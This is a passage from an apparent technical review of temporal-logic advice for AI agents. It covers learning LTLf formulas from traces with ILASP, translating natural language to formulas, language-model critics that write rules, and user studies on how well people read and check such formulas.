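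To learn LTLf formulas with ILASP, Skaisgiris follows an encoding by Ielo and colleagues (2023), which represents a formula as a tree. For G ¬pickup, node 1 is "always", node 2 below it is "not", and node 3 below that is "pickup". The complete logic program has four parts:

| Part | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| the trace | `trace(0, right).` | the recorded episode |
| the formula | `label(1, always). edge(1, 2).` | ILASP |
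| the meaning of the operators | `holds(T, X) :- label(X, eventually), holds(T+1, X), trace(T).` | the encoding |
| the result | `sat :- holds(0, 1).` | the encoding |

The rule for "eventually" in the table means that F φ holds at instant T if F φ holds at T + 1, and a companion rule covers the case where φ holds at T itself. The last line means that the trace satisfies the formula if the top node of the tree holds at instant 0. ILASP must choose labels and edges so that `sat` follows for every good trace and no bad one. Further rules reject any structure that isn't a proper tree, such as one with two labels on the same node.

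Skaisgiris proves that the formulas ILASP can find in this way are exactly the solutions of the original problem, which Ielo and colleagues had not shown. The proof covers plain LTLf, but learning advice requires a modified version that still lacks a full proof.

The modification is necessary because Ielo and colleagues' formulas only describe traces and don't have to recommend actions. In *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (2024), Meli, Castellini and Farinelli had used ILASP to learn rules that do recommend actions, such as the one above, but those rules don't capture the order of events. Skaisgiris combines the two approaches by requiring every learned formula to mention an action and allowing the action to have conditions with variables, such as "pick up G when G is at distance D".

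### Two formulas from five traces

As a first test, Skaisgiris prepared five short games of gem pickup by hand. In the three good ones, the agent collects every gem. The two bad ones end when the agent tries to pick up a gem on a cell that doesn't have one. ILASP returned several formulas that fit all five traces, including these:

- F ∃(G, D).(pickup(G) ∧ dist(G, D) ∧ −1 ≤ D ≤ 1)
- G ¬∃(G, D).(pickup(G) ∧ dist(G, D) ∧ D ≥ 1)

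The sign ∃ means "for some", and dist(G, D) means that gem G is D cells to the agent's right, or to its left if D is negative. The "eventually" formula means "at some point, try to pick up a gem that is no more than one cell away". The "always" formula means "never try to pick up a gem that is one or more cells to your right".

Both formulas come close to the rule a person would write, to pick up a gem only when standing on it, but neither is correct. The "eventually" formula allows a distance of one cell because the agent missed by more than that in the bad traces. It is also true of a game in which the agent picks up one gem correctly and then fails at the next. Skaisgiris treats the "always" formula as equivalent to the correct rule, but it lets the agent reach for a gem three cells to its left. It fits the data only because the missed gems in both bad traces were on the right. One more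 bad trace, with the agent reaching for a gem one cell to its left, would have ruled out both formulas.

ILASP also returned (F right) U pickup. An agent that starts on a gem can satisfy this formula without ever moving right, even though it looks like an instruction to go right before picking something up. This is because "until" requires nothing beforehand if its second part is true immediately.

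### How much data the learner needs

For larger tests, Skaisgiris generated traces on a line of ten cells with three gems. A program that always goes to the nearest gem produced the good traces, and Monte Carlo tree search, which tended to get stuck after collecting a gem, produced the bad ones. For each training set, ILASP had ten hours to find the ten best formulas. Skaisgiris then used each formula to classify 50 new good traces and 50 new bad ones at each of five sizes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

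| Good traces | Bad traces | Run time | Accuracy, 10 cells and 3 gems | Accuracy, 20 cells and 5 gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 seconds | 58% | 59% |
| 3 | 1 | 14 seconds | 48% | 51% |
| 3 | 3 | 48 seconds | 88% | 97% |
| 10 | 0 | 12 seconds | 47% | 48% |
| 10 | 3 | 69 seconds | 87% | 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 496 seconds | 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | over 10 hours | – | – |
| 25 | 25 | over 10 hours | – | – |

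Six traces were enough to learn formulas that also worked on longer lines with more gems. But ten good traces with no bad ones led to formulas no better than guessing, as the problem with tautologies would suggest. A single bad trace didn't help much. From three good traces and one bad, ILASP learned X right, "move right on the second step", which happened to separate those four games. A length penalty favours short formulas that fit by coincidence when there is too little data to rule them out.

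ILASP could not process even fifty traces in ten hours, and that is a tiny dataset by the standards of machine learning. Skaisgiris used an older version of ILASP because newer ones were even slower on this task.

Raising the maximum formula size also increases the run time. With six traces, the search took 5 seconds with a limit of three nodes, 48 seconds with ten and 552 seconds with twenty. Average accuracy on lines of the training size stayed between 84% and 89%, because a short formula is enough for this game. In a game that needs a longer formula, a tight limit could leave the learner with no solution.

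The learned formulas needed variables. When Skaisgiris replaced the variables with separate propositions, such as "pick up gem 3" and "gem 0 is two cells to the left", formulas learned from six traces classified only 51% to 53% of new traces correctly. They generalized poorly because a rule about gem 3 is of little use in a game where gem 3 is somewhere else.

A designer can also give ILASP a template with blanks for it to fill in. With ten traces of each kind, the template G(? → G ¬?), "once this has happened, never do that", cut the run time from 496 seconds to 129. Accuracy was 98% or more on every line of at least ten cells. But of the nine templates that Skaisgiris tried, four had no solution, one ran out of time and one gave formulas no better than guessing. The template G ¬?, "never do this", was as accurate as the best one but took seven hours.

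### Wrong labels and what accuracy measures

To test how mislabelled data affects learning, Skaisgiris started with three good and three bad traces and moved some of the bad ones into the good set. Accuracy on lines of the same size fell from 88% to 78% with one trace moved and to 54% with two. With all three moved, accuracy was exactly 50%, but there were no bad traces left to rule out a tautology. When Skaisgiris moved one of ten bad traces, ILASP ran out of time, presumably because no simple formula could still separate the two sets.

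Penalties are meant to help with such errors, but small penalties made the results worse in tests on the six correctly labelled traces. With a penalty of 2 per trace, a one-part formula that gets three of the six wrong scores 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. A formula that gets all six right beats that score only if it has fewer than seven parts. The learner therefore produced formulas that got many of the traces wrong, and they were right only 48% to 54% of the time. With a penalty of 50, the results were about the same as with no penalties.

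The test data also had labeling problems. On a line of five cells, the formulas from the balanced training sets scored 63% to 66%. Tree search often plays perfectly on such a short line, but its games are labeled bad, so a sensible formula loses points for accepting them. The traces labeled good are not always optimal either, because going to the nearest gem first can take extra steps.

The labels "good" and "bad" therefore record which program played the game. A formula can score well by matching a habit of one of the programs, whether or not the habit is worth copying. One of the most accurate formulas requires that, from every step onwards, the agent move right zero or more times, then left zero or more times, and then pick up a gem. The nearest-gem program satisfies it because it walks straight to its target, which is a good habit, while tree search tends to wander back and forth.

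Another formula printed beside it would be bad advice because it forbids moving left twice in a row. In Skaisgiris's opening example, the agent has to move left three times in a row to reach the second gem. Games like that are common among the good traces, so the printed formula can hardly be the one that classified nearly all of them correctly.

RockSample, the problem in which a rover collects rocks of unknown value, was much harder to learn from. The same kind of planner produced both the good and the bad traces, using many simulations and useful prior knowledge for the good ones and few simulations and little knowledge for the bad ones. From three traces of each kind, ILASP learned formulas that were right 53% to 67% of the time. With ten of each, it ran out of time. Skaisgiris concludes that the good and bad traces were too similar. The weaker planner makes many of the same moves as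 the stronger one and sometimes succeeds by luck.

Separate propositions worked better than variables here. ILASP handled ten traces of each kind in 15 minutes, and its formulas were right 72% to 79% of the time. One of them was

F at-rock-0 ∨ half-sampled

in slightly simplified notation. Since half-sampled is outside the F, it refers only to the first instant, when the rover hasn't sampled anything. What remains is "eventually go to rock 0". This may help to tell careful runs from careless ones, but in any new episode, rock 0 is as likely to be worthless as valuable.

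Accuracy in sorting traces is therefore only indirect evidence that a formula is good advice. The direct test is to give the formula to a planner and measure its reward, which Skaisgiris leaves to future work. A year later, in the RockSample experiments described earlier, learned temporal advice raised a Q-learning agent's rewards.

### Rules learned from a planner's own decisions

Meli and colleagues tested their learned rules in planners for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), such as RockSample. In a POMDP, the agent can't see the exact state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state.

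The rules describe single decisions, so nobody has to sort whole episodes into good and bad. Veronese and colleagues, who extended the method to actions that last for several steps, describe each example as a list of facts that the rules must produce, facts that they must not produce, and the circumstances at the time. For a step on which the rover went east, the rules might have to produce "east" and not "west", given the positions of the rocks and the probability that each is valuable. A 20-step episode can supply up to 20 such examples, while in Skaisgiris's method it counts as one.

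A planner that relies on random simulations doesn't always choose the same action in the same circumstances, so no simple rule will match all its decisions. Meli and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by learning rules together with a level of confidence. They found that the rules stabilized as the number of examples increased.

*Learning logic specifications for soft policy guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023) adds learned rules to POMCP, a version of Monte Carlo tree search for POMDPs. The rules bias the search towards promising actions without excluding the others. The tests used two problems, RockSample and battery. Rules learned from small versions of a problem improved the planner's performance on larger versions and when it had fewer simulations.

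The planner in effect learns from its own play. On a small map it has enough simulations to find good moves, and the rules help it make such moves on maps where it doesn't. They can't make the planner better than its best play on small maps, except by chance, and they will probably also carry over any mistakes it makes regularly there.

According to Skaisgiris, Meli and colleagues likewise found in a 2024 study that planners with learned rules reached higher rewards sooner. In a 2025 follow-up, Veronese and colleagues report that rules for longer-lasting actions significantly reduced the planner's decision time while it continued to perform well.

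### From a sentence to a formula

Learning from traces requires a record of someone or something doing the task. A person who already knows what to recommend may find it easier to write a sentence and let a program translate it. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, divide the translation into steps. For "Get the key and then go to the door", they would be roughly as follows:

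1. Lifting: the program finds the phrases that stand for facts and replaces them with numbered placeholders, giving "Get p1 and then go to p2".
2. Translation: it turns the lifted sentence into a formula, F(p1 ∧ F p2).
3. Substitution: it puts the original phrases back in place of p1 and p2.

An agent needs one more step, grounding, which connects each phrase to a proposition that the labelling function can check. For example, someone has to decide that "get the key" means at(key), which is true when the agent is on the key's square.

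Lifting makes the remaining problem more uniform. "Get the key and then go to the door" and "Open the valve and then start the pump" have the same form once placeholders replace the phrases, so a translator trained on one kind of task is more likely to work on another.

Earlier systems had a general-purpose language model rewrite the sentence with placeholders. English and colleagues found that such a model sometimes makes other changes to the wording, and in one case it dropped the word "eventually". Their system instead uses BERT, a language model that they trained to assign a number to each word without changing the sentence. Words that don't belong to a fact get 0. Different words for the same thing get the same number, so in "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", "asset" and "it" share a placeholder.

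T5, a model that produces the formula one symbol at a time, does the translation. At each step it normally chooses from a vocabulary of about 32,000 items, but the grammar of temporal logic allows only a few. After F, for example, a formula can continue with a placeholder or an opening bracket, but not with ∧. So the program sets the probability of every forbidden item to zero, which leaves between 1 and 20 choices.

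The grammar also removes forbidden symbols during training. Suppose the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.2, the other permitted symbols 0.2 in total, and the forbidden ones 0.6. Removing the forbidden symbols raises the probability of the correct one to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the usual measure of error, −ln p, falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The model no longer has to learn to avoid symbols that the grammar already excludes, so training can focus on choosing between the permitted ones.

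The grammar guarantees that a formula is well-formed, but not that it expresses the intended advice. For example, F p1 ∧ F p2 is as grammatical as F(p1 ∧ F p2), but it doesn't specify the order of p1 and p2.

### How accurate translation is

English and colleagues tested their system on 1,000 sentences from each of three datasets of instructions, called CW, GLTL and Navi.

| System | Training sentences | CW | GLTL | Navi |
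|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with the NL2Spec method | none | 78.6% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| NL2TL, with lifting by GPT-4 | 2,000 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| grammar-forced translation | 500 | 97.7% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| grammar-forced translation | 2,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The last row averages 99.6%, but the task is narrow. The three datasets contain over 20,000 different sentences but only 39, 188 and 142 different formulas, respectively. A training set of 2,000 sentences probably includes nearly every formula the model will need, so the model mostly has to recognize which one a new sentence matches.

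Accuracy was much lower when English and colleagues trained the system on two datasets and tested it on the third. It correctly translated 63.2% of the sentences from CW, 41.1% from GLTL and 21.2% from Navi. NL2TL did worse in every case, with 60.2%, 23.1% and 14.6%. In the same runs, the grammar-forced system scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets it had trained on, so unfamiliar sentences can't fully explain the low accuracy.

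For someone advising an agent in a new environment, the scores on unfamiliar datasets matter more. They suggest that the system would often get the formula wrong unless the designer first collected some examples from that environment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, the models it was compared with, are also several generations old now, and newer general-purpose models might translate far better without special training.

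These scores also depend on what counts as a correct formula. To illustrate the task, English and colleagues translate "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as F(red_room ∧ F green_room), which does not mention the box. Unless the definition of green_room includes it, an agent can satisfy the formula by walking through the two rooms without pushing the box. If the reference formulas in a dataset leave out such details, a system can match every one of them and still miss part of what people meant.

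### A language model that writes rules for another

A language model can also propose its own advice after reviewing what an agent did. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one language model, the actor, to choose actions and a second, the critic, to write temporal-logic rules for the actor. The actor receives a goal in ordinary language, such as "obtain a diamond", and there is no numerical reward.

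At each step, the actor reads a description of the situation and proposes a high-level action, such as mining stone. A program uses automata to check the proposal against the current rules. If the action breaks a rule, the program sends that rule to the actor and prompts it for another action. Otherwise, a lower-level controller carries out the action.

Between episodes, the critic reads the record of what happened and can add or remove rules. Its rules have the form "whenever this condition holds, take (or don't take) that action next". One from the video game Minecraft is

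G(has-wooden-pickaxe → X ¬craft-wooden-pickaxe)

which stops the actor from making a second wooden pickaxe. LogicGuard uses the version of the logic for infinite traces, so the X causes no trouble at the end of an episode.

The critic draws on three kinds of evidence. If the environment rejected an action, such as mining diamonds without an iron pickaxe, the critic can write a rule against trying it again. It also looks for wasted effort, especially repetition. If the rules together left the actor with no permitted action, the critic revises them, and the system uses a minimal set of handwritten rules until it does. Experts also write the safety rules, while the critic's own rules are mainly meant to improve performance.

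The critic can use only conditions that held at some point in the recorded episode. Gokhale and colleagues claim that an episode of N steps can therefore produce at most N rules if every state must keep at least one permitted action. Their proof counts one condition per recorded state. But an agent that has both a pickaxe and wood satisfies at least two conditions, "has a pickaxe" and "has wood", and the critic could write a rule about each. The limit holds only if each condition describes a whole state, which "has a pickaxe" doesn't.

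While a rule is in force, it is a hard constraint, because the actor can't carry out an action that breaks it. Over a longer period it is more like advice, because the system deletes the rule if the actor tries to break it more than a fixed number of times. This frees the actor from bad rules, but the number of attempted violations is a poor measure of whether a rule is bad. An actor that keeps trying to make unnecessary pickaxes will eventually cause the system to delete a good rule, and a harmful rule can survive if the actor seldom tries to break it.

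Gokhale and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the actor and o3-mini as the critic. On 100 household tasks from the Behavior benchmark, which take about 15 steps on average, LogicGuard raised the completion rate by 25% over InnerMonologue, a language-model planner that revises its plan in response to feedback. In Minecraft, where mining a diamond takes a long series of dependent steps, LogicGuard was safer and more efficient than both InnerMonologue and SayCan, another language-model planner.

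The critic still needs propositions to write its rules with. For the household tasks, the system derived them from the goals, the safety rules and the changes it observed while exploring. For Minecraft, Gokhale and colleagues had to choose them by hand.

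## Whether people can read and check the advice

A person can read a formula before giving it to an agent, whether a colleague wrote it or a program learned it. Skaisgiris counts this transparency as an advantage over methods that learn to estimate the value of each state, because people often find such estimates hard to interpret. For advice to be more transparent than a learned value function, four things have to be true:

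1. The formula uses the vocabulary of the task.
2. A person who reads the formula can tell which behaviour it permits.
3. The agent's search follows the formula.
4. A learned value function offers no comparable statement about the agent's behaviour.

### Familiar names, hidden definitions

The names in a formula come from the task, but the labelling function determines what they mean. An earlier example was G(at(key) → ¬X at(nail1)), "don't step on nail 1 straight after taking the key". Toro Icarte and colleagues define at(key) by the key's location, so the same formula can give different advice depending on where the key is recorded as being after the agent picks it up. If the recorded location stays on the original square, the advice applies only to the move off that square. If the location moves with the agent, at(key) stays true while the agent carries the key, and the advice forbids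 stepping on nail 1 all the way to the door.

A labelling function can also be wrong. If the designer leaves nail 3 off the list of nails, the wording of "always avoid nails" stays the same, but an agent can comply with it while standing on nail 3. Someone has to compare the labels with the map to find this error. That is harder if the labelling function is a neural network that processes camera images, because part of the advice's meaning then depends on a component that nobody can read. A learned formula may also reflect wrong "good" and "bad" labels on its training games, and people can't find those errors by reading the formula.

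Familiar names may even encourage mistakes. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to real things, participants sometimes reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. Similarly, someone who reads ¬at(door) U at(key) may check it against their knowledge that locked doors need keys, rather than against what its symbols mean.

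### How well people read and write short formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tests how well people understand LTL. A robot-planning talk attended by two Brown University researchers prompted the study. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Greenman and colleagues began with 90 students on an applied logic course, who wrote questions and answered each other's. They used the answers to draw up a list of likely misconceptions, which they then tested on 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas described simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether given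 traces satisfied a formula.

A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, also covers LTLf. The table combines the two studies.

| Group | Logic | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | LTL | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | LTL | 24% | 47% |
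| 31 beginners, before a lecture on LTL | LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after the lecture | LTL | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students of LTLf planning, 2023 | LTLf | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of LTLf planning, 2024 | LTLf | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from an LTLf symposium | LTLf | 20% | 34% |

Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them. Comparisons between groups are less reliable because the questions differed. For example, the symposium researchers did worse than the LTLf students. But the students had just had lectures on the subject, while the researchers answered a random selection of questions with no introduction to LTLf. Checking a formula against a single trace was easier. The three LTLf groups got 2% to 8% of those questions wrong, and the two beginner groups got 20% to 27% wrong.

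Several of the misconceptions would matter for advice:

- Many people treated "until" as weak until, which doesn't require its second part ever to happen. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake.
- Some people believed that in φ U ψ, φ has to stop being true when ψ becomes true. The logic allows φ to continue.
- People often left out "always" when writing formulas. Someone who writes gem-right → right, meaning "whenever there is a gem to the right, go right", has given advice about the first move only.
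- One researcher translated "the red light is on in exactly one state" as F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This also permits a light that flashes several times before it goes off for good, because F can refer to the last flash. Three other answers from researchers contained the same kind of mistake.
- Some people wrote "and" where they needed "if … then".

Participants had no software to check what their formulas meant, and most were students. In practice, a tool may reveal some of these mistakes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that it won't if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

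### Three formulas from gem pickup

The mix-up between "and" and "if" also occurs in Skaisgiris's thesis on learning advice. In gem pickup, the agent should try to pick up a gem only when standing on it. Before running the learning program, Skaisgiris writes down the formula that it should ideally find. Without the variables, this is

G(pickup ∧ distance = 0)

Skaisgiris explains the formula as a rule about picking up a gem when its distance is 0, and claims that it fits all three good games in the training set. But the formula requires a successful pickup at every instant, so the first of those games, which begins with a move right, violates it immediately. An agent could satisfy it only by starting on a gem and never moving.

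The formula for the intended rule is G(pickup → distance = 0), which requires nothing at instants without a pickup. The program learned a third formula, G ¬(pickup ∧ distance ≥ 1), which means "never pick up a gem that is one or more cells to the right". The table shows the part inside G for each formula during the first good game.

| Instant | Action | pickup ∧ distance = 0 | pickup → distance = 0 | ¬(pickup ∧ distance ≥ 1) |
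|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | false | true | true |
| 1 | pick up | true | true | true |
| 2 to 4 | left each time | false | true | true |
| 5 | pick up | true | true | true |

This game satisfies the learned formula but not the one with "and", so the two are not logically equivalent, although Skaisgiris says they are. The learned formula isn't equivalent to the intended rule either, since it lets the agent reach for gems on its left. Every game that satisfies the "and" version satisfies the intended rule, and every game that satisfies the intended rule satisfies the learned formula, but neither is true in reverse.

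The notation may have contributed to the mistake. Skaisgiris finds the "and" formula more readable as a logic program, in which the main line is

`label(2,pickup(G),T) :- dist(G,D,T), -1 < D < 1.`

The line only defines which pickups count at this node of the formula. Another line makes the node true at instant T only if the agent carries out one of those pickups at T, so the result is still an "and". The first line looks like a conditional rule about when to pick up because the sign `:-` means "if".

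The third example is (F right) U pickup. Skaisgiris gives four traces that satisfy it to show how ambiguous a learned formula can be as a recommendation. In the traces, a dash means that the agent neither moves right nor picks anything up.

| Instant 0 | Instant 1 | Instant 2 | Instant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | pick up | right |
| – | right | pick up | – |
| pick up | – | – | – |
| – | – | pick up and right | – |

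The last trace can't occur in gem pickup, where the agent takes one action at a time. The other three traces share little besides a pickup.

The formula has an exact meaning, but its wording suggests a different one. It is true if the agent's first action is a pickup. Otherwise, the agent has to pick something up at some point and also move right, either in the step just before its first pickup or later. Someone who reads the formula as "go right before picking up" will therefore misjudge some games. For example, "left, pick up, right" satisfies the formula, although the agent goes right only after the pickup. "Right, left, left, pick up" violates it because the agent goes right too early.

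All three formulas are short and use only words from the game. Each becomes clear once someone works through a trace by hand, but this takes longer than reading the formula.

### Judging everything a formula permits

To check advice properly, a person has to consider every behaviour that satisfies it. Siu and colleagues tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to the operators. For example, G[0, 10] (x < 5) means that x stays below 5 from time 0 to time 10.

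The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from formal-methods research groups. Each saw 30 combinations of a formula and a map from a simple game of capture the flag. The blue team wins by carrying a flag home while avoiding red agents, which never move. For each combination, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

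On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that the formula did so would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants usually judged that a formula guaranteed a win, even when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

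Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident either way. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

The experiment presented the formulas as symbols, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The symbols therefore can't be the only source of difficulty, and translating a formula into English may make it more pleasant to read without making it easier to check.

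The task held advice to a stricter standard than it needs to meet. "Pick up only when standing on a gem" is good advice, but it would fail the test because 118 of the 119 six-step plans that comply with it don't collect both gems. Even so, a person who wants to know what advice leaves open has to reason about everything it permits.

Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier evidence in 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

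### Can training or tools help?

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance by having them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas for a game in which an agent has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. This time the only possible answers were that the formula guarantees a win or that it doesn't.

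One group only judged whether each formula was valid. The other two had to draw routes on the map before answering. They needed three winning routes that satisfied the formula to call it valid, or one losing route that satisfied it to call it invalid. One of these two groups also had software that checked whether each route satisfied the formula.

Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so this score is not clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%. The scoring also put the group with feedback at a disadvantage, because participants could give up and guess after failing three times in a row to draw a suitable route, and Hurley and colleagues counted every such guess as wrong. The method may therefore help slightly more than the scores show, although drawing three winning routes can also reinforce the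 habit of looking only for success.

A tool can produce the examples instead. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes *STL Debugger*, which generates a signal that satisfies the user's formula. If the signal shows something the user didn't intend, the user revises the formula and tries again. Even with their background in logic, the tool's developers found this useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, but that is not a controlled test. For advice, the most useful example would often be a bad game that satisfies the formula, because people tend to overlook such games.

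Longer training may work better than a single session. In Vinter's experiments, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents teaching material based on the known misconceptions. One question is whether x must become false when y becomes true in x U y. It targets a specific misconception that general practice with examples may not correct.

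### What the formula leaves out about the search

Even someone who understands a formula perfectly may fail to predict what the agent will do, because the formula is only part of what directs its search. A person who reads "get the key" may expect the agent to walk around a wall. Toro Icarte and colleagues' R-MAX agent may try one square after another along the wall, because its background knowledge function ignores walls. To predict this, a person needs to read that function as well as the advice.

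Planners have similar hidden settings. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' planner lost some of its games even with the advice "never touch a ghost". Its selection advice guaranteed safety for only three steps ahead. That limit isn't in the formula, so a reader might expect a player that doesn't get caught.

The formula also becomes less useful for predicting the agent's behavior as the agent learns. On the nail map, agents told to go to every nail and agents told to avoid nails both ended with optimal policies, although someone who knew only the advice would have expected opposite behavior.

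Soft advice is a poor description of what an agent does because the agent is free to depart from it, though this freedom also protects the agent from bad advice. A hard constraint is more informative because the agent's behaviour has to satisfy it, provided that the labels and the model are right. With soft advice, a person can reliably predict only which options the agent will try early, and only with some knowledge of how the program ranks them.

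### What a value function shows

The weights of a neural network don't mean anything to a person. Siu and colleagues contrast them with the symbols in a formula, which have defined meanings. But the outputs of a value function estimate future reward, and a person can compare them for the actions available in any state.

In the earlier example with two routes to the red door, an accurate value function gives 987 for the move towards the nails and 980 for the move towards the detour. A person can tell from these numbers that the agent will cross the nails and gain 7 points by doing so. Someone relying on the advice "always avoid nails" would predict the wrong route. The value function is therefore a better guide than the advice to what a trained agent will do in a particular state.

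On the 25-by-50 map, a designer could display the best action on every square, once for an agent with the key and once for an agent without it. The four-room maps have far too many combinations of state and action for a person to inspect them all, but they can still look up individual states, or follow the best action from one state to the next to see a whole route.

A value function contains no short, general statement such as "get the key and then go to the door". A person would have to infer that pattern from many entries or from sample routes. A person also can't tell from a high value why a square is good, since it might be near a key, a door or a cookie. The estimates may be badly wrong in states the agent has rarely visited, and the values don't indicate which ones are wrong.

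An advised agent still learns from reward, so people still need to inspect its value function to see what it has learned to prefer. They can also read the advice formula, which states what someone recommended.

### Reading, predicting and correcting

Hurley and colleagues draw on a framework that separates perceiving what a system does, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. They argue that a person who has to approve a system must be able to predict its behavior. For advice, the corresponding abilities are reading the formula, predicting what the agent will do and correcting it when it goes wrong.

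Reading is the skill researchers have measured most directly. In studies by Greenman and colleagues, most people could explain a short formula correctly, but complete beginners were right only about half the time. In experiments by Siu and by Hurley, people did much worse at judging everything a longer formula permits.

Those two experiments also measured a kind of prediction, but only for an agent whose plans always satisfy the formula, not for one that can depart from its advice. Neither experiment compared the advice with a value function. Researchers could do so directly by showing one group the advice and another the values, then asking both to predict the agent's next few moves at different stages of training. People might well predict better from the advice early in training and from the values later.

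A formula's clearest advantage should be that it is easy to correct. Replacing one "and" with "implies" repairs Skaisgiris's rule for every layout of gems, whereas correcting a value function by hand could mean changing thousands of numbers. However, the person first has to notice the mistake and then write the new formula correctly. Every group in Greenman and colleagues' studies did worst at writing formulas, and none of the experiments tested whether people could repair an agent's behaviour by editing its advice.

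A correct edit may also come too late. Correcting the formula halfway through the R-MAX agent's training changes the order of the remaining trials but can't recover the steps the agent has already wasted. If the agent has tried everything it can reach, the edit has no effect. A person who dislikes the final policy then has to change the rewards or turn the advice into a constraint.
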